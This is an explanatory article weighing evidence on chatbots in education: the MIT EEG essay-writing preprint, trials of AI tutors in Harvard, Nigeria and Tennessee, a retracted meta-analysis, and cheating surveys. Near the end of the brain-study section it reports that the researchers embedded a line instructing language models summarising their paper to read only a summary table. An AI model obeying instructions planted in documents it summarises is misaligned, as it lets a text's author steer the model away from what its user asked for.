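College teachers are much surer that chatbots weaken critical thinking than the evidence allows. Elon University and AAC&U, an association of American colleges and universities, surveyed 1,057 American faculty members in autumn 2025 for *The AI Challenge* (2026). In the survey, 90% said generative AI would diminish students' critical thinking, and 66% expected a large impact. The survey went to mailing lists instead of a random sample, and Elon University's *Elon/AAC&U national survey* (2026) calls it non-scientific. Worried professors may have been more likely to answer.

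Professors see things that a student questionnaire can miss. Some told the Washington Post about students who handed in fluent, well-organized papers but couldn't explain the ideas in them, and others who handed in working code but couldn't say why it worked (张). These accounts are good evidence that students hand in work they don't understand, but weaker evidence that they have lost an ability, because students who never thought about the topic couldn't explain it either. To know whether today's students reason worse than those of 2019, teachers would need results from the same supervised task in both years.

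Students report less harm when asked about themselves. *Educational impacts of generative artificial intelligence on learning and performance* (2025) reports that nearly 48% of Chinese engineering students believed AI had enhanced their independent thinking, and only a small minority felt it had weakened their critical thinking. In a worldwide survey of more than 8,000 higher education students, about 20% of those who used AI said they found it harder to solve problems without it (张). By contrast, most of the American students in the RAND survey thought AI harms critical thinking in general. The surveys asked different people different questions, but people may also judge others more harshly than themselves. In the 2023 survey, 4% of students said they used ChatGPT to write essays, and 11% said their peers did.

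## The brain-scan study of essay writers

The fourth claim is that regular chatbot use causes lasting changes in brain activity that go with poorer thinking. People who make it usually cite one experiment from the MIT Media Lab. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 adults as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. They posted the 206-page paper, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, as a preprint in June 2025, before peer review. Many people called it a brain-scan study, but the researchers took no images of anyone's brain.

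### What the headset recorded

Each participant wore a cap with 32 electrodes that measured tiny voltage changes on the scalp 500 times a second, a method called electroencephalography, or EEG. The voltage changes when large numbers of brain cells are active together. Software splits the signal into slower and faster rhythms, called bands. The main ones here, from slow to fast, are delta, theta, alpha and beta. Researchers associate theta with working memory and mental effort, but each band accompanies several kinds of mental activity.

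EEG measures the timing of brain activity well but its location poorly. The BS Detector's newsletter article *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* borrows the writer Tim Urban's comparison of EEG to microphones outside a baseball stadium. A listener could tell when the crowd was cheering and perhaps whether the game was close, but not much more.

The main results concern connectivity, a statistical measure of how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another a moment later. For two electrodes A and B, a simple version of the model is

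B now = a × (B a moment ago) + b × (A a moment ago) + noise

If b is clearly different from zero, the earlier signal at A helps to predict B, and this is called a connection from A to B. Kosmyna and colleagues used all 32 electrodes and several past readings, calculated the strength of each connection separately for each band, and discounted links that ran only through a third electrode. Higher connectivity means that signals from different parts of the scalp predict each other better, not that the brain has grown more or stronger nerve fibers.

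### Three essays each

The participants were 18 to 39 years old and came from five universities around Boston. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of 18. In each of three sessions, participants picked one of three questions from the SAT, such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support, and had 20 minutes to answer it. One group could use only ChatGPT, one could use any website except chatbots, and one had no tools.

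The writers without tools generally had the strongest connectivity. The researchers report that the ChatGPT group's total connectivity was up to 55% lower in the slow bands but only about 7% lower in the slower part of the beta band. They also write that connectivity fell steadily as outside help increased, but in a direct comparison the ChatGPT group had somewhat higher theta connectivity than the Google group (0.920 against 0.826).

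After each session an interviewer asked the participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The first time, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not do it, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups, and none of the ChatGPT users got a quotation right. The question came as a surprise that time, and most of the gap disappeared once people expected it. Four ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly after the second essay and six after the third, compared with two in each of the other groups both times. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one after the third essay more than a fifth of the time.

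ChatGPT users also felt less sure than writers without tools that the essays were theirs. After the first session, nine ChatGPT users claimed full ownership and three claimed none, while 16 of the 18 writers without tools claimed full ownership. But only six Google users did, and the number of ChatGPT users claiming full ownership rose to 12 by the third session.

### What happened after the swap

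The claim of lasting harm comes from an optional fourth session, in which nine people from the ChatGPT group wrote without tools and nine from the group without tools used ChatGPT. They hadn't known about the swap, and everyone wrote about a topic they had already covered.

The former ChatGPT users had higher connectivity than the unaided group did in its first session, but lower than that group's peaks in the second and third. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as lingering under-engagement from using AI. Practice is a simpler explanation, because the unaided group's connectivity had jumped between its first and second essays, and the former ChatGPT users were writing their first unaided essay in the study. Teachers also gave these essays high scores, which doesn't suggest that the writers had lost much.

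The other nine people showed higher connectivity when they used ChatGPT than the original ChatGPT group had in its three sessions. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Georgetown University neuroscientist Adam Green said this was the opposite of what one might expect. Kosmyna suggested that timing might matter and that students could benefit from trying a task alone before using a chatbot.

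The paper gives contradictory accounts of who could quote their essays in the fourth session. According to the results section, seven of the nine people using ChatGPT that day failed, compared with one of the nine writing alone. According to the discussion section, the people who failed were the former ChatGPT users, who wrote alone that day. Slashdot, a technology news site, repeated the second version as fact. That version would be evidence that a memory problem persists after people stop using ChatGPT, while the first would mean the problem went away as soon as they wrote for themselves.

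The first version is more believable. By the third session, 12 of the 18 people using ChatGPT could quote correctly, and they probably wouldn't have become much worse at it when they wrote every word themselves.

### Cognitive debt

Kosmyna and colleagues call the harm they suspect "cognitive debt", a metaphor from software. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Cunningham compared shipping immature code to taking on a debt in 1992, because the team saves time now but has to make repairs later. The harm suspected in the MIT paper is that people who repeatedly let a chatbot do their thinking save effort now but later become weaker at critical inquiry, less creative and easier to manipulate.

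The experiment measured none of these later harms. The main evidence for the debt is that the former ChatGPT users reused phrases common in the ChatGPT group's essays and kept to a narrow set of ideas. One of these phrases was "before speaking", which could easily have come from the essay question, which asked whether we should always think before we speak. The researchers call this finding preliminary and say they need more participants to confirm it.

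The term "cognitive debt" has spread much faster than the evidence for it. It now also appears in research on programming, where Storey uses it to mean a team's loss of shared understanding of its own software.

### Too few people and too many tests

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed criticism in a *Commentary* on the preprint. They calculate that a study like this would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a strict standard, but even the more usual 80% would require about 100 people, nearly twice as many as took part. Small studies tend to miss real effects and overestimate the ones they find. Some comparisons between essay topics involve only two to four essays per group. But the difference in the first quoting result is so large that the small numbers hardly matter.

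The evidence from the fourth session is weaker still, because only half of each eligible group returned, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't. Green adds that rewriting an old essay may draw on different mental resources from writing about a new topic. No returning group kept its old tool, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of repeating a topic.

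The number of statistical tests is another problem. With 32 electrodes there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs in each band, counting each direction separately and including each electrode paired with itself. Even if ChatGPT had no effect at all, about 51 pairs would pass the usual 5% test by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for this where necessary. Stanković and colleagues object that the paper doesn't explain which tests the correction covered, or how the researchers chose the roughly 1,000 analyses they ran. The BS Detector predicts hundreds of false positives even after a correction. That is too pessimistic if the correction covered every test, but readers can't check whether it did.

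Other gaps make the study hard to reproduce. The researchers collected complete data from 55 people but reported on 54, apparently to keep the groups equal, and didn't explain how they chose whom to leave out. One chart includes people who switched from Google to writing alone, although the Google group had no fourth session. The researchers also give few details on how they decided that a quotation was correct.

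### Does less brain activity mean worse thinking?

People who have ChatGPT write an essay read and click more and type less than people who write their own. The BS Detector points out that EEG would probably pick up a difference even if both were thinking equally hard. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity could reflect shifts in attention, a different strategy or lower motivation.

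Kosmyna agrees that more connectivity isn't necessarily better. According to Scientific American, she said it could be a sign of deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. The researchers interpreted rising connectivity in the group without tools as a sign of stronger networks, but when connectivity fell in the ChatGPT group from one session to the next, they suggested that practice had made people's brains more efficient. Either explanation may be right, but EEG alone can't show which, and the experiment had no test of reasoning or learning that could settle the question.

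The Google group's results also count against the idea that outside help builds up cognitive debt. Its members had help too, yet quoted their essays about as well as the people who had none. The trouble with quoting seems to come from having something else write the sentences.

### From preprint to "brain rot"

Kosmyna told TIME that she didn't want to wait for peer review because she feared some policymaker would soon decide to "do GPT kindergarten" (quoted in *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time*, 2025). TIME's article, published on June 17, 2025, mentioned the small sample and the lack of peer review, but its headline was about eroding critical thinking skills, which the experiment hadn't tested.

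Social media dropped these cautions. A thread on Twitter, which had about 17 million impressions within a day, claimed that ChatGPT had cut brain connectivity by 47%. The number probably comes from the alpha band, where the paper reports 79 significant connections for the writers without tools and 42 for the ChatGPT users:

(79 − 42) ÷ 79 = 0.47

Stanković and colleagues explain that a "significant connection" here is one that was clearly stronger in one group than in the other. If so, the ChatGPT users had the weaker link in 79 pairs of electrodes and the stronger link in 42, which would not be a 47% loss of connectivity.

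In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answered "No!" to the question of whether chatbots make people dumber. They asked journalists to avoid words such as "stupid", "brain rot", "harm", "damage", "brain scans" and "terrifying findings". Axios quoted this request but still used "brain-rot" in its headline, *AI's great brain-rot experiment* (2025). A week later, AIwire published *AI Is Making Us Dumber, MIT Researchers Find* (2025). The tone hadn't changed much by September 2026, when Betts (2026) called the results "horrifying" in the headline of *Scientists Scanned ChatGPT Users' Brains In A Groundbreaking Study*.

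The researchers were partly responsible for the alarm. In their paper, they wrote of "a likely decrease in learning skills" and included a section on cognitive "deficiency". They also wrote that ChatGPT users did worse over four months, although each had used ChatGPT in the experiment for at most an hour. MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage* presents the core finding as a warning that overreliance on AI may reduce brain connectivity and memory.

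Kosmyna and Hauptmann also complained that people had used chatbots to summarize the paper. They had planned for this by including a line that tells language models to read only a summary table. Kosmyna told TIME that chatbots had made up the claim that the study used GPT-4o, but the BS Detector found that the paper does mention GPT-4o.

Headlines about brain damage could themselves do some harm. Pirate Wires, an American news site, argued that people who wrongly believe a tool has damaged their brains will expect less of themselves and find it harder to adapt.

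### What the experiment supports

The study was still a preprint when *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, cited it in September 2026. No journal version or independent replication seems to have appeared since. Kosmyna and Hauptmann said peer review could take up to two years and welcomed feedback, but they don't seem to have published a reply to Stanković and colleagues.

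The study's best-supported finding is that people remember little of the wording of an essay they have just written with ChatGPT if they don't expect questions about it. That matters if a teacher wants students to know their own texts. The finding is weaker evidence about understanding, because a student can forget every sentence and still know the argument. Interviewers asked participants to summarize their main points, but Stanković and colleagues note that the paper doesn't report the answers.

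The study provides no evidence of lasting harm to the brain. The researchers analyzed brain activity only while participants wrote their essays, and participants presumably kept using chatbots as they liked between sessions. Before each essay, the researchers also recorded everyone's brain activity during two minutes of mental arithmetic and two minutes of rest. Comparing those recordings from the first session to the last would have been a better test of whether ChatGPT changes the brain beyond the task itself, but the BS Detector could not find the results in the paper.

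## Whether AI tutors raise learning

Optimists claim that students learn much more with a chatbot than from ordinary teaching. This claim should face the same test as the fears. It passes only if students who used the AI later do better without it than similar students who spent the same time learning another way.

High expectations for AI tutors often start from results with human tutors. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1984 study by Benjamin Bloom in which students with a private tutor scored two standard deviations (SD) above students in ordinary classes, enough to put an average student at about the 98th percentile. Later tutoring programs have produced much smaller gains. Contractor and Reyes cite an average gain of 0.29 SD from structured human tutoring, which is still large for an education program.

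### What makes a chatbot a tutor

An AI tutor usually runs on the same model as an ordinary chatbot, but with different instructions and software around it. If a student types in 8¼ ÷ 3¾, a plain chatbot will normally give the answer, 2⅕, and the working. A tutor might ask her whether to start by converting both numbers to improper fractions or by dividing the whole numbers, and then leave the division to her.

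The easiest way to get this behavior is to give the model instructions before the student's first message. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tutor for a Harvard physics course that was told to keep students active and not overload them. With instructions alone, the tutor didn't reliably guide students through problems with several parts, so the researchers wrote software that presented the parts in order. They also supplied complete worked solutions, because they didn't trust GPT-4 to solve the problems itself.

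Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, went further with Numi, a middle-school math tutor that appears beside the exercise on the screen. A student who doesn't know how to begin can press a help button, and Numi offers two possible first steps, one of which is a common mistake. After a wrong answer, Numi goes through the solution step by step, and the student can ask about any step she doesn't follow.

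### Compared with a good class

The most impressive result comes from the Harvard tutor. The study compared it with active learning in a physics course of 194 students. In active learning, students work on problems together and the instructor gives feedback. This usually works better than lecturing, so it was a demanding comparison. One group studied surface tension at home with the tutor while the other covered the same material in class. A week later the groups swapped and studied fluid flow. Everyone took a short test before and after each lesson.

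The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after a class and 4.5 after a session with the tutor. The median therefore rose by 0.75 points in class and 1.75 with the tutor, which is why Kestin and colleagues wrote that students learned "more than twice as much" with AI. The ratio is large partly because the gain in class was small. After adjustment for earlier physics results and other differences, the tutor's advantage was 0.63 SD, enough to move an average student in the class to about the 74th percentile. The researchers think this underestimates the advantage because some students scored too close to the maximum to show further gains. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 60 in class. When the study appeared in the journal Scientific Reports as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), the abstract no longer included the phrase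 "more than twice as much".

Each of the 194 students should have taken one test after a tutor lesson and one after a class, but the analysis includes only 142 tests from the tutor lesson and 174 from the class. If the students who skipped the tutor lesson at home were less diligent, the tutor's results look better than they should, although the adjustment for earlier results removes some of this bias. Students also took each test right after the lesson, so nobody knows how much of the advantage lasted until the final exam.

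The researchers credit the gain mostly to feedback on demand and to students setting their own pace. Videos and exercises with worked solutions would also let students set their own pace, without AI. The AI lessons included videos, and according to MindShift, Kestin had given the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in class. The experiment had no group that studied the same materials at home without the tutor, so we can't tell how much the AI contributed. Kestin and colleagues recommend using the tutor to introduce new material before class and advise against replacing teachers with it.

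### Compared with no extra lessons

De Simone and colleagues tested a program at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. They offered extra English lessons after school to first-year senior secondary students, typically aged 15, and chose participants by lottery from the 52% who were interested. Those chosen could attend twelve 90-minute sessions. Students worked in pairs at a shared computer, using Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt that made Copilot act as a tutor, then walked around the room and kept them on task. The other students in the lottery got no extra lessons.

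After six weeks, the program group scored 0.31 SD higher on a supervised paper test. The test included questions about AI and computers, which the control group had had less chance to learn about. The gain in English alone was about 0.24 SD. The program group also scored 0.21 SD higher on the schools' own English exam. This is the most convincing of the three results, because the researchers didn't write the exam and it covered far more than the program had.

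The World Bank researchers put the gain at one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. This holds only if an ordinary year there adds no more than about 0.2 SD, so the figure reflects how little students normally learn as well as how good the program was. They also estimate that a full school year of sessions would produce a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 SD, about as much as Bloom's private tutors did. That estimate assumes later sessions help as much as early ones, but no student attended more than twelve.

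The program gave students up to 18 more hours of supervised English than the control group got. Eighteen hours with a teacher and no computer would probably have helped too, and older software might have as well. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school program in India that used adaptive learning software without a chatbot and raised scores by 0.23 SD in Hindi and 0.37 SD in math, though it took four and a half months. In Ghana, an hour a week with an AI math tutor on a phone raised scores by 0.36 SD, but again the comparison was with students who didn't get the phone.

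Many students in Nigeria also missed the final test. The researchers have results for 64% of the program group and 50% of the control group. They still found a gain after allowing for the distortion this uneven dropout could have caused. But the largest school makes up about a third of the sample, and without it the effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

A newer trial in Sierra Leone avoided the problem of extra time. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed the research for Stanford University in November 2026, report that 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 used a Google tutor in half of their normal math lessons for eight weeks. These students scored 0.26 SD higher than students with standard lessons. Google's own team ran the trial with a partner. The lessons also included teacher-set goals and class discussions, so the gain wasn't all due to the chatbot. The trial is still good evidence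 that lessons built around an AI tutor can raise learning more than ordinary lessons where ordinary teaching is weak.

### Compared with the same software without AI

The Numi experiment is the best test of what the AI itself adds. In March 2026, more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent one math class on the platform. Everyone got the same videos and exercises, but only a random half got the AI tutor. The rest saw a worked solution whenever they made a mistake. The researchers also put a random half of the students under a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on.

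A week later the students took a test with four questions, two on the topic they had practiced and two on a topic that other students had practiced. The second pair served as a check, because if the AI group had just contained better students, it would have done better on both pairs.

Neither the tutor alone nor the mastery rule alone improved learning, although the rule raised the share of students who got three answers right in a row by 29 percentage points. Some of them probably got there by guessing or by seeing enough similar questions. Students with both the tutor and the rule did slightly better on the easier of the two practiced questions, which 40.2% of them answered correctly, against 37.0% of those with only the rule. The two groups did not differ on the matching question from the other topic.

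This gain of about 3 points is small and uncertain. If the tutor had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 6.5% of the time, and the researchers looked at several outcomes, so one near miss isn't surprising. Scores on a single right-or-wrong question with a success rate of 37% have a standard deviation of about 48 points:

√(0.37 × 0.63) ≈ 0.48

The effect size is therefore about 0.06 SD, a tenth of the Harvard result. A single question is a noisy measure, which makes any effect look smaller in standard deviations. The lesson also hadn't taught much. Students who practiced without the tutor or the rule did only about 4 points better on the practiced topic than on the other one, and the tutor added nearly another 4 points.

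In the practice session logs, students with the tutor and the mastery rule were 8.5 points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake than students with only the rule. They also took almost three minutes longer to get back to a correct answer. Since the class lasted about 50 minutes, they got through fewer questions and had less time for the harder exercise that followed. FutureEd reported that the advantage did not extend to harder problems, but it is unclear from this experiment whether the tutor fails on hard problems or students had too little time for them. The website also lagged on the first days, which probably hurt the tutor's results because the AI group needed it more. Oreopoulos told the reporters that for now the aim was to show that AI "has a little bit of benefit".

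### Why students avoid tutors that hold back answers

The researchers added the mastery rule, which requires three correct answers in a row, because they expected students to ignore the tutor without it. A student who can look at the solution and move on has little reason to answer a chatbot's questions about her mistakes. Under the rule, copying one answer isn't enough to move on. Even so, only about 42% of the students who had the tutor typed a real math question or comment to it. Most of the tutoring happened because Numi stepped in after mistakes without being asked.

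Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why the hint-giving tutor in Turkey didn't raise exam scores above those of the textbook group. Students may have stopped trying once they noticed that it wouldn't give them the answer. That is a guess, but other studies also find that students don't much like such tutors. In an experiment with 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain, which Walker and colleagues summarize, a chatbot that taught by asking questions engaged students more than one that answered directly, but the students found it less helpful.

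Trials like those in Nigeria and at Harvard show what an AI tutor can do for students who use it. In Nigeria a teacher was in the room, and the Harvard tutor was part of a course at a selective university. Outside an experiment, a student who is tired of hints can switch to ChatGPT. A school can choose a tutor that withholds answers, but it can't make students use it at home.

Holding back the answer isn't always good teaching either. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students who studied how to design multimedia lessons. After each attempt, some students immediately got the correct answer with an explanation, while others first got encouragement and hints. Those who got the answer right away scored higher on the final test, and those who got hints reported more mental effort. Because the students had already made an attempt, they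 could use the answer to see what was wrong with their own thinking, unlike students who paste in a question before reading it.

### A retracted average

For about a year, the best-known evidence that ChatGPT improves learning was a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University in China published it in Humanities & Social Sciences Communications in May 2025. They combined 51 studies from November 2022 to February 2025 and reported an average effect on learning performance of 0.867, in the same units as the other effect sizes here. An effect that large would lift an average student to about the 81st percentile. It is almost nine times the median effect in Kraft's collection of trials and about three times the effect of human tutoring.

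A meta-analysis gives more weight to larger studies, because chance affects them less. Take three invented studies of the same chatbot.

| Study | Students | Effect size (SD) | Students × effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.05 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 0.30 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 0.90 | 36 |

The plain average of the three effects is 0.42. Weighted by the number of students, the average is

(20 + 30 + 36) ÷ 540 ≈ 0.16

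This method assumes that all three studies measure the same true effect and that their results differ only by chance. That is rarely plausible in education, since the studies use different tools, tests and students. Researchers often use a random-effects model instead, which allows the true effect to vary between studies and so gives small studies relatively more weight. If the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average for the three studies is 0.28.

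One copying error can change the result substantially. If study C really found 0.09 and somebody copied it as 0.90, correcting the figure would lower the random-effects average from 0.28 to 0.14. Small studies can also inflate the average when nobody makes a mistake, because the ones that overestimate an effect are more likely to get published.

Critics reported both problems in Wang and Fan's paper. Soon after it came out, Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, complained on LinkedIn that Wang and Fan hadn't assessed the quality of the 51 studies, and that 33 of them had fewer than 35 students using ChatGPT, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). Other critics reported numerous errors in the data taken from the original studies, inconsistent reporting and faults in the analysis in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from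 Wang and Fan (2025)*. They had written to Wang and Fan, and when two weeks of correspondence resolved nothing, they asked the journal's editors to consider a retraction.

The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026. The notice, quoted in NEPC (2026), doesn't list the errors. In it, the editor cites "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermine confidence in the analysis and conclusions, and says the authors had not responded. The retraction means that nobody should rely on this estimate of the effect, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero or negative.

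By then the paper had spread widely. In May, GovTech found 492,000 visits and 270 citations listed on the publisher's website, and Forbes had put the paper on a list of AI papers that everyone should read. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reported more than 500 citations by July, though citation counts depend a lot on the database. Wang and Fan had recommended that governments promote ChatGPT in education. Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh argued that a meta-analysis was premature only two and a half years after ChatGPT's release (University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026)). 404 Media's *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) wrongly attributed the paper to Nature. It appeared in Humanities & Social Sciences Communications, a separate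 and much less prestigious journal from the same publisher.

### Small average gains and large losses

Contractor and Reyes calculated an average gain of 0.19 SD from 14 randomized experiments, with a likely range of 0.08 to 0.29, and this is the best replacement for Wang and Fan's retracted figure. They left out their own experiment at Middlebury. They combined the 24 estimates within each experiment before using a random-effects model, so that an experiment with four tests didn't count four times. The average gain is less than a quarter of the retracted figure, but it would move an average student to about the 58th percentile and is nearly twice the median in Kraft's collection.

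The range reflects uncertainty about the average effect. Some ways of using a chatbot fall below its lower end of 0.08 SD, as in Turkey, where students with the plain chatbot lost 0.19 SD. The average also combines experiments with different tools and comparison groups, so it doesn't describe any particular chatbot or lesson.

It also can't predict what happens when students use chatbots on their own. Suppose that a chatbot raises scores by 0.3 SD for students who use it for explanations and lowers them by 0.3 SD for students who have it do the work (both figures are invented). In a supervised experiment, 80% of students might use it for explanations:

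0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = +0.18

If only 20% of students use it that way at home, the same chatbot does harm on average:

0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.18

The second split is plausible. In the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied, 81% of established users outsourced their homework, although the careful users there gained nothing either.

Many experiments give both groups the same amount of time, but students who choose how long to work may spend less time when they use ChatGPT. In a Brazilian experiment by Barcaui, which Walker and colleagues summarize, 85 business students prepared a presentation with either ChatGPT or traditional resources and decided how long to work. The ChatGPT group reported spending 3.2 hours and the other group 5.8. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group did worse. These students may have learned as much per hour as the others, but they worked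 little more than half as long.

Semester-long experiments are also less encouraging than the average. At an American university, 155 students in a discrete mathematics course could get AI feedback on their proofs. Those who got it early did better on homework but no better on exams without AI. In a Turkish online economics course with almost 29,000 students, personal study messages written by AI raised midterm scores a little but did not change final exam scores.

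### What Stanford's reviewers found

Walker and colleagues draw on a Stanford collection of research on AI in education, which held 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026. Only 52, about 3%, met the reviewers' standard for showing cause and effect. In the group's previous review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), 20 of 818 papers did, so the evidence is growing quickly. But most of the studies are preprints, and most of the new studies of students took place at universities, with only five in American schools.

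Walker and colleagues select studies more strictly than Wang and Fan, but their selection has gaps. Neither the Harvard experiment nor the Nigerian one is among the 52, probably because the collection draws mainly on a single preprint server. A language model did the first round of sorting and may have rejected good studies. Walker and colleagues cite the MIT experiment with essay writers, which is among the 52, as evidence that AI users did worse on assessments without AI, but that assessment asked people to quote their own essays. They also describe the gain from Numi with the mastery rule as significant, which it isn't by the usual 5% standard.

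Walker and colleagues mainly conclude that students are more likely to benefit from asking AI to explain unfamiliar material than from having it do the assignment, though neither use has consistent effects. Students often enjoy learning with AI more and find it clearer or less tiring, even in studies where they learn no more than others. The March review had found that purpose-built tutors looked more promising than general chatbots, but the November review no longer supports this as a general rule. In an experiment with 241 German students in grades 7 to 9, for example, students learned no more from a chatbot with added prompts about learning strategies than from standard ChatGPT. Walker and colleagues think that what a tutor tells students may matter more than whether it is called a tutor. No study in the review shows whether gains last beyond the short term.

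The most encouraging results from American schools are for Coursemojo, an AI tool for reading and writing lessons. In two studies with a total of about 4,800 sixth-graders, students who used it scored 8 to 10.5 points higher on state tests than similar students who had ordinary lessons. However, the researchers didn't assign the tool at random, and in one study a second standardized test showed no difference.

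The evidence on teachers comes from just 12 studies, some of which also looked at students. In England, science teachers who had ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 31% less time preparing lessons, or 25 minutes a week, and the quality of the lessons didn't fall. In a US trial with 874 teachers, students finished more assignments when their teachers got AI summaries of the students' work, but their scores didn't improve.

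Two trials found opposite effects on the students of weaker teachers. Tutor CoPilot, a program that suggests to human tutors what to say next, made American students 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and up to 9 points more likely if their tutor had a low rating. In a Turkish trial of 193 teachers, some got a general AI assistant for a semester and the rest taught as usual. Average exam scores didn't change, but students whose teachers had the assistant became less motivated, although they hadn't been told about it, and scores fell in the classes of the lower-performing teachers. The Turkish teachers mostly had the assistant write teaching materials, which they used with few changes, while the American tutors got suggestions during conversations that they still had to carry on themselves.

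## Whether cheating has increased

The fifth claim is that a larger share of students hand in work that isn't their own than before November 2022. Cheating was already common by then. Don McCabe, a business professor at Rutgers University, found very high rates among university students in the 1990s and 2000s, with up to 96% of business students in one study reporting some form of cheating. Similar surveys found rates between 61.3% and 82.7% before the pandemic, according to 112.ua's *School Cheating*, which summarizes an essay by the Stanford education researcher Victor Lee.

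High schools had similar rates. Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024) cites surveys of more than 70,000 students between 2002 and 2015, in which about 64% had cheated on a test. Challenge Success, a Stanford-affiliated nonprofit, has surveyed high school students for more than 15 years, and its co-founder Denise Pope said in *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023) that 60% to 70% typically reported at least one kind of cheating in the previous month.

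The Challenge Success questionnaire lists specific acts, such as copying material word for word or looking at someone else's answer during a test, rather than asking students whether they cheat. The 60% to 70% includes everyone who admits to any of these acts, so a student who once glanced at a neighbor's quiz counts the same as one who buys all her essays.

### Surveys before and after ChatGPT

The best-known evidence against an increase is *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee, Pope and colleagues, 2024), which compared surveys from three American high schools before and after ChatGPT's release. More than 1,900 students took part. Cheating was about as common as before, though the changes differed by type of cheating. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,354 students at six high schools a year and a half after the release about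 cheating, their use of chatbots and which uses they considered acceptable. It concluded that chatbots had not altered the pattern of cheating.

The 2023 answers could hardly have shown a large rise, because only 13% of American teenagers were using ChatGPT for schoolwork that year. Suppose that 65% of students already cheated in some way, that users and non-users were equally likely to be among them, and that every single user then cheated with ChatGPT. The share of cheaters would grow by only

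0.13 × (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points.

A count of students who cheat at all also doesn't measure how often they cheat. If 65 out of 100 students copied one assignment a month in 2022, and the same 65 now have a chatbot write four a month, the amount of cheating has quadrupled but the survey result is still 65%.

The wording of older survey questions may also lead students to leave out chatbot use. In Phi Delta Kappan, an education magazine, Lee, Pope and Sarah Miles compare the share of students who reported paraphrasing or copying a few sentences from another source without attribution in the past month. It was 21% to 30.1% in 2019, depending on the type of school, and 24.8% to 31.2% in 2023. They call the difference noise. But a student who has had a chatbot write a paragraph may not think she copied it from a source.

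Questions about whole papers are clearer. Lee, Pope and Miles report that about one in ten students hand in papers written entirely by AI, and that a similar share handed in copied papers long before chatbots. The summary of Lee's essay gives 11% for the early sample and 15% for larger samples from 2024 and 2025. These were different students, so the increase may not be real.

### Getting honest answers

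All these surveys rely on students to admit what they did. Pope thinks students are surprisingly honest because the surveys are anonymous, and that if anything they understate how often they cheat. Disciplinary records undercount cheating much more, because a university can only investigate what somebody has noticed. Turnitin, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, puts investigations for AI misconduct at 5.1 per 1,000 students.

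Evidence that students hide AI use is sometimes weaker than it looks. The Hechinger Report describes a survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates in which 60% said they used AI and 90% thought the average student did, and treats the gap as a sign that students may not report their own use accurately. But if 60% of students use AI, the average student does use it, so the 90% were right.

Researchers can word questions about cheating so that students find it easier to answer honestly. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) asked a Georgia Tech class of about 120 how often they had cheated with AI, instead of whether they had. A list experiment makes honesty easier still, because nobody can work out what any one student did.

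The researchers split the students into two groups at random. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses", and each student reports only how many are true of her. The other group reads the same four plus "I used AI to cheat". A student in this group who answers "three" has admitted nothing, since nobody knows which three she means. Suppose the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3. Chance decided who was in which group, so the harmless statements should be true about equally often in both, and the difference must come from the extra statement:

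2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3

About 30% of the students have therefore cheated with AI. The method fails to protect a student who agrees with all five statements, because her answer reveals that she cheated, so researchers try to include one harmless statement that most people will reject.

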